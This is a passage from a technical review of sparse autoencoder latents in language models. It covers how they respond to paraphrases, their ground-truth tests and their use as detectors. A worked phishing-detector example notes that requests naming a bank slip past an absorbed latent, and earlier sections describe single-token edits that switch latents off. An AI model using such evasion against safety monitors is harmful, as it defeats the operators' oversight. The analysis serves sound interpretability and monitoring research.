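The synonym test selected the most active latents, so those that entered or left the selection must have been weaker. Such changes may hardly matter. Suppose a text activates 5 latents at a strength of 20 and 45 at a strength of 1, and a synonym replaces 15 of the weak ones with 15 others. The overlap falls to 70 percent, but the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 0.99. Weighting the overlap by activation would show how much of the 30 percent loss comes from weak latents.

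This objection doesn't apply to the latents that Li and colleagues deliberately switched off, many of which were among the strongest. But those results describe the worst case. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so each position allows roughly that many replacements. A success shows that at least one replacement turns the latent off, and the synonym test suggests that harmless replacements rarely do.

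### Small edits and large changes of meaning

Li and colleagues had no direct measure of meaning, so they used edit distance, the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They assumed that the distance in meaning between two texts is at least L₁ and at most L₂ times their edit distance, for some positive constants L₁ and L₂.

Neither bound fits language well. The lower bound implies that replacing a word with a synonym always changes the meaning by at least L₁, and that a paraphrase with entirely new words must be far from the original in meaning. The upper bound holds for any finite set of texts if L₂ is large enough, but then it allows a single edit to change the meaning greatly, as when changing "now" to "not" reverses the meaning of "the treatment is now safe".

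Some of the altered texts in the paper clearly mean something else. In the headline "Federated sales decline in August", "sales" became "defenses". In "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", "Depot" became "UITableView", a term from app programming, and the overlap with the original fell to 24 percent. The new headline no longer names the company, and a latent for software should fire on it. Li and colleagues found that the models' own summaries of altered texts rarely mentioned the new token, but this was an informal check. Asking people whether the labelled concept was still present would be a better one.

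Li and colleagues give stronger examples, in which a single word expresses the concept and the edit is made elsewhere in the text. One latent in Gemma-2-9B fires on verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and then hurled a radio against a post, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" stopped the latent from firing on "hurled". The edit makes the sentence odd, but the verb still describes the same action. Li and colleagues show only two latents of this kind, chosen for their clear labels, so we can't tell from these examples how common such failures are.

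The comparison also favors the probes, because Li and colleagues selected the changes for their effect on latents, not on probes. A shift in the activations that is unrelated to a probe will usually have little effect on its output. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, the component of a random shift along any given direction is typically only a fiftieth of the shift's length. A fair comparison would also select one-token changes to fool the probe, and count how often each detector fails.

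The probes also had an easier task, because many words in a headline can indicate a broad concept like "business", whereas a latent may respond to one detail. The published figures cover only texts that have the concept, so a probe that labels too many texts as having it would also miss very few. The probes do show that information about the broad topic survived in the activations, but each measures only one direction, so they can't show that the activations as a whole barely changed.

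### Latents under ordinary rewording

Other studies avoid worst-case edits by using texts that a careful writer might produce. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fired and had it write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. The method doesn't use a label, so a badly worded label can't lower the score.

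Tian and colleagues tested latents from a Gemma-2-2B dictionary of about a million. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, most fired on more than half of the new passages, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. They also showed people 62 new passages on which a latent had failed to fire, mixed with controls. People judged 79 percent of the 62 indistinguishable from passages on which the latent did fire, compared with 83 percent of passages on which it had fired.

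This makes it unlikely that the language model simply wrote bad examples. A latent may still respond predictably to a pattern narrower than its label, which people miss when they read only a few passages. Absorption would also lower sensitivity. The test left out 79 percent of the sampled latents because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. Latents that depend on a long context may well behave worse.

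Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested paraphrases of particular texts. For latent i, they estimated

Sᵢ = P(i fires on a paraphrase of x, given that it fires on x)

In Top-K SAEs for GPT-2, common latents, which fire at least half of the time, had an average sensitivity of 0.96 or higher. For rare latents, the average fell from 0.65 in a small dictionary to 0.59 in one that was four times as wide and activated four times as many latents.

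They varied the two settings separately and found that the number of active latents, k, was mainly responsible. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.65 to 0.50, while quadrupling the width made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that sensitivity fell with width in seven kinds of SAE. Their dictionaries were much wider, with up to a million latents compared with 12,288, and absorption can occur more often in wider dictionaries. The tests also differ, since a new passage about the same thing can vary more than a paraphrase.

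Sensitivity varied a lot between models. For rare latents, it was about 0.65 in Gemma-2-9B and between 0.93 and 0.99 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. "Rare" here means firing on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, which is frequent for an SAE latent, and the averages exclude anything rarer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of a text before applying the SAE, although they had trained it on single tokens, so their numbers may differ from the sensitivity of a latent measured at a particular word.

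Rewording a text to change one latent also changes others. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* tested rewrites that each targeted a single latent. Rewrites targeting a latent that responds to forms of "to be" reduced its activation by 66 percent on average and changed the other active latents by 17 percent. For a latent that responds to introductory phrases, the figures were 9 and 26 percent, so the rewrites affected the other latents more than the target. Some of those changes are correct, because latents for grammar and punctuation should respond when the grammar and punctuation change.

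### The cutoff in a Top-K dictionary

Suppose k is 2 in a Top-K SAE and the four highest-scoring latents have scores of 5.00, 1.02, 1.00 and 0.40. If a paraphrase lowers the second score to 0.99 and leaves the others unchanged, that latent's activation drops from 1.02 to zero because the third latent now ranks above it, even though its score has changed by only 3 percent.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues define the margin as the gap between the last score kept and the first one rejected. As k, the number of active latents, increases, the cutoff falls where scores are closer together. The share of inputs with a margin below 0.01 rose from 10 percent at k = 32 to 54 percent at k = 128. Reconstruction also improved, so choosing k by reconstruction error would tend to produce a more fragile dictionary.

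A latent's distance from the cutoff predicted whether it would stay active after a paraphrase. Of the latents closest to the cutoff, 94 percent dropped out, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest away. One rare latent fell from 128th, the last place available, to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. Competition between latents doesn't explain every case, because a latent can stay in the top k and still be inactive if its score is no longer positive.

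This mechanism gives a practical reason to distrust weak firings. It also fits the synonym test by Li and colleagues, in which the strongest latents never switched off. But it can't fully explain low sensitivity, because the million-latent dictionary Tian and colleagues tested has no fixed number of active latents.

### Training latents to survive a paraphrase

Huang, Jiang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem during training by adding a penalty. It applies when a latent that is active on the original text doesn't score clearly higher on the paraphrase than the latents just below the cutoff. On texts not used to design the method, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.47 to 0.56, while reconstruction error rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888.

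Simpler fixes did worse than the new penalty in the first round of tests. Rewarding the SAE for activating the same latents on both texts raised sensitivity by 7 points, compared with 12 for the new penalty. Widening the margin everywhere lowered sensitivity by 16 points and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

The benefit did not carry over well to other models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 0.8 points for Gemma, where fewer inputs had a thin margin to begin with. For GPT-2, the gain was also smaller than the effect of changing the test texts. The same untreated dictionaries scored 0.59 on the first set and 0.47 on the second.

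A more serious concern is that a repair may also keep latents active on unrelated texts. A latent that fires on everything would have perfect sensitivity, so a good repair should keep latents active only on true paraphrases. Huang, Jiang and colleagues checked this by pairing texts with the wrong paraphrases. After the repair, the share of latents that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between true and wrong paraphrases grew only from 0.238 to 0.248. Most of the improvement came from latents staying active more often whether or not the paraphrase matched the text.

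### Concept scores in vision models

In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained part of an SAE to score chosen concepts in images, such as "beard", from 0 to 1 and to locate them in the picture. The rest of the SAE learned freely. They then made small adversarial changes to the pictures and measured how far the distribution of concept scores moved at each layer, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions.

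For portraits, the shift in a vision transformer was largest in an early-to-middle layer, at 0.225, and smallest in the last layer, at 0.119. In a ResNet-18, the shift grew steadily with depth, from 0.066 to 0.109. The scores became less certain in every layer of both networks. For the broader ImageNet pictures, the scores became more certain in the transformer's first layers, so uncertainty alone isn't a reliable sign of an altered picture.

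A shift in these scores means something different from Li and colleagues switching off a latent. Ding and colleagues changed the pictures to fool the vision model, so its activations may really have moved towards the wrong concepts, in which case accurate scores would move too. The scores could also be wrong from the start, since the training labels came from other models that sometimes mislabel pictures.

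Ding and colleagues therefore retrained the vision model rather than the dictionary, updating one layer at a time on a mixture of normal and altered pictures. The concept scores then shifted less in every layer they tested, and layers with larger initial shifts tended to give larger gains in accuracy on altered pictures. But a large gain in accuracy didn't always come with a much smaller shift. Retraining the last ResNet layer they tested raised accuracy on altered portraits from 40 to 68 percent, the largest gain of any single layer in that network, but reduced the shift in its concept scores only from 0.109 to 0.106.

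## Whether the model, the dictionary or the label is at fault

Ding and colleagues responded to shifting concept scores by retraining the vision model, whereas Huang, Jiang and colleagues retrained the dictionary. Which repair makes sense depends on the source of the mismatch. Suppose a latent labelled "sarcasm" misses most sentences marked as sarcastic. The model may not represent sarcasm at all, or the dictionary may fail to recover the model's representation of it. The label may be wrong because the latent responds to something else, such as exaggeration. Or the test data may be skewed, for instance because annotators marked every joke as sarcastic. Recall is low in all four cases, so we can't identify the cause from the score alone.

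### Board games with known positions

Nobody can list everything that a language model represents about ordinary text. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by studying two small models that predict moves in board games. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", but the moves determine which piece stands on each square, so a program can label every position without error. For chess, this gives 768 concepts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

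The researchers trained over 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. *Coverage* is the highest F1 that any single latent achieves for a concept, averaged over all concepts. *Board reconstruction* can use several latents for one concept. It predicts that a concept is present whenever any latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for that concept fires. The table compares the best SAEs with linear probes and with SAEs for an untrained model, which has the same design but random weights.

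| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from the chess model's activations, so a missing concept can't explain the coverage of 0.48. Bad annotation can't explain it either. Much of the gap comes from requiring a single latent for each concept. Many latents fire on combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent has high precision but low recall for each piece, so it adds little to coverage but a lot to reconstruction. Reconstruction, which combines latents in a simple way, reaches 0.85, compared with 0.98 for the probes, and this remaining shortfall is due to the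 dictionary. Its exact size is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives the SAEs only 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

The games also provide a clear case of wrong labels. Linear probes failed to distinguish white pieces from black ones, but they could distinguish "mine" from "the opponent's", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Someone who tried only the first pair of labels would have concluded that the model lacks a linear representation of the board. Similarly, one latent seemed to detect a knight on either e2 or e7. Karvonen and colleagues suggest describing both cases as an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank. That square is e7 when White is about to move and e2 when Black is.

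### Scores that an untrained network can reach

Skewed test data can produce a good score even when features don't match the concept. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so the number of moves played predicts much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues showed this effect with an SAE for the chess model's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Excluding pieces on their starting squares lowered the SAE's reconstruction score from 0.52 to 0.01. Excluding these pieces and the empty squares lowered the linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98, so its high score didn't depend on this shortcut.

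An untrained network helps find such shortcuts because it has learned nothing about chess. Karvonen and colleagues compared the two networks on concepts that matter for strategy. The table gives F1 scores for four of them.

| Concept, for the player about to move | Probe, trained model | Best latent, trained model | Probe, untrained model | Best latent, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can capture en passant (a rare pawn move) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
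| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork (attacks two major pieces at once) | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The latent for en passant matches the concept well, and the match depends on what the model learned. The latent for having a queen scores even higher, but an untrained network scores nearly the same, so the score is almost no evidence that the model learned the concept. An untrained network can score this well because players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, and the length of the move list indicates how far the game has gone.

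For "can give check", the dictionary is at fault. The probe's scores show that the trained model represents this concept and the untrained one doesn't, yet the best latent is hardly better in the trained model. It may do little more than fire all the time. If a concept is present in a share p of positions, a latent that always fires has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

which is 0.52 when p is 0.35.

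We can't attribute the low score on forks to the dictionary, because the probe does badly too. Karvonen and colleagues infer that the model probably doesn't represent forks linearly, and say that further experiments are needed to determine whether it represents them at all. A more flexible classifier wouldn't settle this by itself, because the activations contain the positions of the pieces, and a sufficiently powerful classifier could compute the forks from these even if the model never does.

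### Artificial activations with known features

In the board games, we know the concepts but not the directions along which the model stores them. Researchers can choose both by generating the activations themselves. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and gave each a 0.00625 probability of being active, so about 20 were active at a time. They matched their SAEs to these numbers, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which nobody could do for a real model.

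A BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Two other designs also recovered almost none of the directions, while the ordinary Top-K SAE recovered 99.9 percent.

A simple estimate suggests how an SAE can reconstruct activations from the wrong directions. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given vector. That direction accounts for about 12 percent of the vector's squared length by chance, and the SAE can use 20 latents at once.

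Korznikov and colleagues then gave the features unequal frequencies, as in real data. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Top-K now recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. So a dictionary can miss a rare concept even when the model represents it perfectly.

These features occurred independently, unlike most concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger generator with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It arranges 10,880 of them in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, and adds correlations between features. They recommend testing dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

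None of the designs tested was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, improved reconstruction by exploiting interference between features without learning the features themselves. The generator also reproduced problems known from language models, including the trade-off between precision and recall as L0 changes.

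If the dictionary misses a feature in such a test, the dictionary is always at fault, since the feature exists and the test labels are exact. However, every artificial activation is a sum of feature directions by design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail if real activations have a different structure.

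### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while keeping the decoder columns close to their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This barely lowered the label scores, from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.88, and lowered explained variance from 0.85 to 0.79. They conclude that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found the model's own features, and they present this as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs in general.

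They also ran a causal test called RAVEL, which replaces the values of selected latents for one city, such as Paris, with their values for another, such as Tokyo. The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as which language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the SAE with nearly random columns scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

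This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a column can change a lot while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction. A column of length 1 can be the sum of 0.8 times that direction and 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the starting one. Each column can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, far more than a random column would have. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a column has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but a column may be useful at a lower similarity.

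Fixing the columns completely is a better control. It lowered the causal score in layer 12 substantially, to between 0.55 and 0.59, so learned directions do help to edit the model there. The gap was much smaller in layer 19, at 0.49 against 0.51 for the ordinary SAE, and in Llama 3 8B, at 0.49 against 0.53. But an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of complete failure at the intended change and complete success at preserving the rest. The ordinary SAE barely did better than that in these two settings, so we can conclude little about random directions from the small gap.

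### An audit of the benchmarks

A difference between two dictionaries may also come from the benchmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench by repeating each test on the same SAE with five random seeds, tracking the scores of other SAEs during training, and, where possible, comparing scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly. In the first, a classifier learns from biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and the score measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents most associated with gender. In the second, removing the latents for one profession should damage that profession's classifier more than the others. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained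 SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data, the first test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at its standard setting. Chanin advises against using either test.

The most reliable test trains probes on a few latents at a time, using 113 datasets. On artificial data, tests of this kind tracked the true quality of the SAEs reasonably well, but their scores levelled off near the maximum too early. With 16 latents, probes detected single features with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the average similarity between matched latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

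The tests were also poor at comparing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, the best variant was different for each seed.

Automated label scores were fairly repeatable. On the SAE that Chanin examined, a difference between two single runs had to be about 0.016 to be reliable, so the gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between the ordinary and nearly random SAEs is only just large enough. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and Chanin couldn't check these scores against the truth because artificial activations come without text to describe. The audit also left out the absorption score, which diagnoses one particular failure rather than measuring general quality.

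### Latents that depend on the random seed

Another way to isolate the dictionary's contribution is to train it twice. If a latent doesn't fire on the word "short" in one run but its counterpart in the other run does, the model can't be the cause of the difference, because it was the same in both runs.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of Top-K SAEs on the same data in the same order, with different random starting weights. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two runs shared 42 percent of their roughly 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M and 30 percent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.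 Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many unshared latents had good labels, though on average their labels scored lower than those of shared latents. One unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but the latent's closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A label can predict a latent's firings well even if another training run does not produce that latent.

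How much the dictionaries disagree depends on their design. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activity were more stable than Top-K SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier studies of GPT-2 in which smaller SAEs of this kind shared over 90 percent of their latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two seeds. Longer training increased the overlap for Top-K SAEs, while wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, which may partly explain any agreement between dictionaries in that collection.

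Some of the disagreement between runs may be superficial. Suppose a model represents a property in a plane, and one run covers the plane with three latents spaced 120 degrees apart. A second run finds the same three latents rotated by 60 degrees. The closest latents from the two runs have a similarity of cos 60° = 0.5, so none counts as shared, although both runs found the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, produced this kind of instability with artificial data: their SAEs recovered the right subspace but divided it differently in each run. In real models, they found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Individual unstable latents matter little, and most respond to rare details of spelling or wording.

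A mismatch that appears in every run may still come from the dictionary rather than the model. Absorption lowers the dictionary's training loss, so we would expect it to recur with any seed.

### Whether models compute with nameable features

Blaming the dictionary for missing a feature assumes that the model has a definite feature to find. The strong form of this assumption is that a model computes with a fixed set of discrete features, each with its own direction, and that people could in principle name them all. Paulo and Belrose connect it with the hope of listing every feature in a model, which might let someone verify that the model will never lie. If the strong form is true, there is one correct dictionary, and any other is wrong to the extent that it differs.

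The board games are some of the best evidence in its favour. Both models learned only from lists of moves, yet their activations contain discrete facts that we can name, which the untrained networks largely lack. But the rules of chess already divide the game into pieces and squares, and nothing divides ordinary language so neatly. A probe also can't show that a model uses what the probe detects. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength and put successful probes near the bottom. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The causal test in layer 12 of Gemma does this. Learned directions did better than random ones in that test, but a direction can be useful without being a discrete unit.

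Paulo and Belrose draw the opposite conclusion from the differences between seeds. They regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide the activations into categories, which we can then divide further, and not as a list of what the model truly uses. They note that dictionaries agree less as they get wider, whereas we might expect them to agree more if they were converging on a definite list. The failure to find a single canonical width also supports their view.

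A defender of the strong hypothesis can answer that SAE training is a bad way to search for the features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between dictionaries to a training objective with many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves. The artificial data support this answer, because they were built from a definite list of features and most SAEs still missed nearly all of it. Disagreement between dictionaries is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. SAEs with nearly random columns also get good label scores, so those scores are weak evidence in its favor.

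The better evidence against the strong hypothesis comes from studying models' representations directly. The circles for days and months and the curve for the length of a line represent quantities that have no natural division into discrete features. Engels and colleagues found that models use the circles to answer questions. These examples are enough to show that the hypothesis doesn't hold for all features, but they don't show how much of a model's representation is like this.

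An intermediate view is that the real units are often subspaces, which different dictionaries divide in different ways. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues fit this view well. Korznikov and colleagues are more sceptical. To test whether small groups of latents do better than single ones, they trained probes on the five most useful latents for each concept. Probes on the best partly random SAEs were only 3 to 8 percent less accurate than probes on ordinary ones, though five latents may be too few to cover a subspace that a dictionary has divided into dozens of pieces. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that people label and edit latents one at a time, which makes little sense if only groups have a meaning.

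Models seem most likely to contain both discrete and continuous features, in proportions nobody has measured. If so, researchers have to decide concept by concept whether a dictionary has "failed".

### Diagnosing one mismatch

Suppose a latent in a language model is labeled "refund request". Annotators have marked 1,000 emails in a collection as refund requests. The latent fires on 400 of them and on few other emails, so its precision is high and its recall is 0.40.

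We start with the test data, because every later step relies on them. We reread the 600 missed emails and find that 100 only mention a refund policy. Checking only the misses would bias the result in the latent's favour, so we also reread the 400 hits, all of which are real requests. Recall rises to 400 / 900, or 0.44, so bad annotation explains little of the problem.

Next we test whether the model represents the concept. A linear probe that we trained on other emails, with its threshold set to match the latent's precision, detects 850 of the 900 requests. A probe on an untrained copy of the model still detects 600. Most requests contain the word "refund", which a probe can detect even if the model doesn't understand the email. We therefore compare the probes on the 250 requests without that word, such as "I want my money back". The trained model's probe detects 220 of these and the untrained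 model's probe only 20, so the trained model represents the concept. If its probe had failed, we would have tried other formulations of the concept before concluding that the model doesn't represent it, as with "white" and "mine" in chess.

The latent might also match by luck, since the dictionary has tens of thousands of latents to choose from. To test this, we train a second dictionary with fixed random decoder columns and search it for the best detector of refund requests. That detector's F1 is 0.25, compared with about 0.6 for our latent, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

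Now we read the 500 missed requests and find that 450 of them mention a flight. The latent fires on only 10 requests that mention one. The label "refund request that doesn't mention a flight" would raise recall to 390 / 440, or 0.89. This label is more accurate, but it would be strange for a model to have a feature for it.

We train four more dictionaries with different seeds to test whether the exception comes from the dictionary. In two of them, the closest latent fires on most of the flight emails. The model is the same in every run, so the exception must come from the dictionary. In our original dictionary, a latent for air travel fires on the 450 missed emails, and its decoder column points partly along the probe's direction. When we remove only that part of its contribution, the model no longer answers that the customer wants a refund. Removing an equally large contribution along a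 random direction doesn't change the answer.

The air travel latent has therefore absorbed the refund concept on these emails. Retraining the model would be pointless, and the more accurate label would only describe the gap. Combining the two latents could help find refund requests, but the air travel latent also fires on flight emails that don't ask for a refund. The probe we already trained finds refund requests better than the combined latents would.

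## What the mismatches cost when features are used as detectors

Suppose a company wants to flag messages that ask its language model for help with phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords). It finds a latent labelled "phishing" and flags every message on which the latent fires. In a sample of 100,000 messages, 1,000 ask for such help. If the latent matched its label, it would fire on exactly those 1,000. How a real latent fails depends on the kind of mismatch.

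### A phishing detector

If the concept has split, the dictionary might have one latent that fires on the 600 requests for phishing by email and another, which the company has not found, that fires on the 400 requests for phishing by text message.

If absorption is the problem, the phishing latent might fire on every phishing request except 150 that name a bank. On those 150, a latent for bank names fires instead and carries the phishing direction. The bank-name latent also fires on 3,000 harmless messages about banks.

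A polysemantic latent might fire on all 1,000 requests and, just as strongly, on 2,000 messages about gardening.

| Detector | Missed requests | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, email latent only | 400 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Split, both latents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorbed, phishing latent only | 150 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Absorbed, with the bank latent added | 0 | 3,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
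| Polysemantic | 0 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 1 |

The split does no harm once the company finds the second latent. Absorption is harder to repair, because each extra request that the bank latent catches comes with 20 false alarms. The 15 percent of requests that the detector misses also follow a pattern. A scammer who always names a bank is never flagged, and could discover this by trial and error.

The polysemantic latent's precision would be even lower if phishing were rarer. With 100 phishing requests instead of 1,000, it would fall below 0.05. A higher threshold wouldn't help, since the latent fires equally strongly on both topics.

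The company could instead label some messages and train a linear probe on them. A probe also makes errors, but it learns from examples of phishing, so it doesn't depend on how a dictionary divides the activations.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Latents should arguably still help when labelled examples are few or unreliable. If a dictionary has already isolated the concepts, a classifier only has to select a few latents, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

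*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this argument on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a tweet expresses happiness. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this "SAE probe" with five methods that used the model's activations directly: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each method by AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

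They made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They reduced the number of training examples to as few as two.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- For eight tasks, they tested on a different kind of text, such as a translation.

SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression in all four conditions, on average across datasets. They also did worse with plentiful, balanced data.

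A method that does worse on average can still be useful for the tasks where it does best. The researchers therefore imagined a user who tries every method on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plentiful data, this user would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes would slightly lower the average test result. Adding them brought no meaningful gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, though the researchers did not repeat the test on different kinds of text.

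A latent that is narrower than its label can make a detector less accurate. For example, a latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was only 0.64. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and silent on the French one. A company that tested its phishing latent only on English messages could miss a similar failure in other languages.

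An earlier study, which combined information from all the tokens in a text, had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting text about biological weapons. The main experiments here used only the last token. When the researchers combined the latents' activities across tokens on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the competing methods still used only the last token. The win rate fell to 8.7 percent once the researchers added a competing probe that learns which tokens to attend to, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison.

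The most favourable result for latents involved wrong labels. In a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, at least two of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the language models considerably more often than did a logistic regression trained on the original labels. But the latent and the regression were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

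### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents detect the concepts in their own labels. The study used four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and took 500 concepts per layer from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept. Some of the negative examples were difficult because they used a related word in a different sense. Methods that needed training received 144 labelled examples per concept.

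The second test was steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a concept. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
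|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent that carries the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

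The latents were poor detectors of the concepts their labels named. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised the average AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so for many concepts the dictionary contained a much better detector than the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But even the latents chosen with labelled examples barely beat a classifier that only counts words, and someone with those examples could have trained a probe. The ranking changed little when the researchers added enough negative examples to bring each concept's frequency down to about 1 percent, as in the phishing example.

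A later study found better results for steering with SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that *AxBench* had underestimated SAEs because of how it selected and labelled latents. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fired mostly on posts with a given tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with little apparent effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though prompting still did better.

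This shows that some latents steer well, but it doesn't reverse the result for a concept that a user chooses in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, whereas *AxBench* sampled from existing labels. When they steered with 100 random latents and their existing labels, the results were largely consistent with the low scores in *AxBench*. Their concepts were also simpler, which may be why prompting improved too. They say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all latents while they tuned it for each, but Wu and colleagues describe tuning it for each concept as well. They did not compare latents with probes as detectors, so their work doesn't change the detection results.

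### Good detectors that the model may not use

The linear probe in *AxBench* was one of the best detectors and one of the worst tools for steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two activations,

x₁ = c + n

x₂ = n

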